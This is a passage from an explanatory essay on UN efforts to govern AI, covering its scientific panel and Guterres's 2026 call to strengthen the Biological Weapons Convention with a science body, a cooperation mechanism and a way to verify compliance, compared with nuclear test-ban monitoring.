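Governments have a separate forum, the Global Dialogue, which Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, co-chairs. Keeping scientific assessment apart from political negotiation helps protect the experts' independence, but it leaves governments free to ignore their findings. In their July interviews with UN News, Tammsaar and Bengio spoke of the need for some form of universally accepted guardrails.

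Amandeep Gill is a personal link between the Panel and the meetings of 2018. The organizers of the June symposium had scheduled him to speak as India's disarmament ambassador, and by 2026 he was the UN's Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In the UN's announcement of the Preliminary Report, he praised the report for putting the realities of AI into "a shared scientific language". But the Panel's documented origin is the Advisory Body, and its resemblance to Pauwels's proposal may only mean that several people saw the same need.

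### AI and biological weapons

Pauwels had warned UN officials about the biological danger before she published the report. At her December 2018 seminar for the Department of Political Affairs, she said hostile actors might hack AI technology for "pathogen or toxin attacks" and attack supply chains (United Nations, 2018). Eight years later, the Secretary-General gave a related warning.

The argument at the Security Council's September 2026 meeting had been about new rules for AI. In December, Guterres turned to an existing treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological weapons. The ban applies whether or not a state uses AI to design a weapon, so governments do not need a new prohibition, but they do need better ways to detect violations.

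On 7 December 2026 Guterres sent a video message to a working group in Geneva that was discussing how to strengthen the Convention. Biological weapons, he said, could "unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He acknowledged the promise of AI and biotechnology but warned that they make it easier to obtain the means to develop such weapons. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he named three gaps in the Convention:

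- it has no permanent body to assess developments in science and technology;
- it has no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation;
- it provides no way to verify that states comply.

A permanent scientific body would come closest to what Pauwels wanted. It could follow advances in AI and laboratory automation between diplomatic meetings and warn governments when a step no longer required an expert. This gap would also be the easiest of the three to fill, because states could accept scientific advice without opening their laboratories to inspectors. A cooperation mechanism might help poorer countries with weak laboratory security, which Pauwels expected to be especially vulnerable.

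Verification is much harder, as a comparison with nuclear testing shows. In the International Telecommunication Union's 2019 compendium, the organization that monitors the nuclear test ban described a planned network of 337 facilities around the world, about 90 per cent of them already running, to detect shock waves, sound and radioactive traces from an explosion. Machine-learning software found 10 to 15 per cent more events than the older system, with a similar percentage of false alarms. AI could improve this monitoring because a nuclear explosion sends out signals that instruments can detect far away.

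A biological weapons programme may not produce any such signal. The equipment that grows microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so an inspector may have to infer its purpose from records, orders and staff. If researchers do more of the design work on computers, they leave even less for an inspector to see in the laboratory. AI might help by searching purchase records for suspicious patterns, but a legitimate vaccine maker could buy many of the same things as a weapons programme.

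Guterres's warning resembles the one Pauwels gave in 2018, but this is poor evidence that she influenced him, because by 2026 AI companies and former biosecurity officials were warning of the same danger, with recent cases to support them. The reforms Guterres sought would cover only part of the attack that Pauwels imagined in 2019. A scientific body under the Convention could study how hackers might use an automated laboratory to make a dangerous microbe. Health ministries, social media companies and the press would have to respond to the false warnings about contaminated medicines that followed in her scenario.
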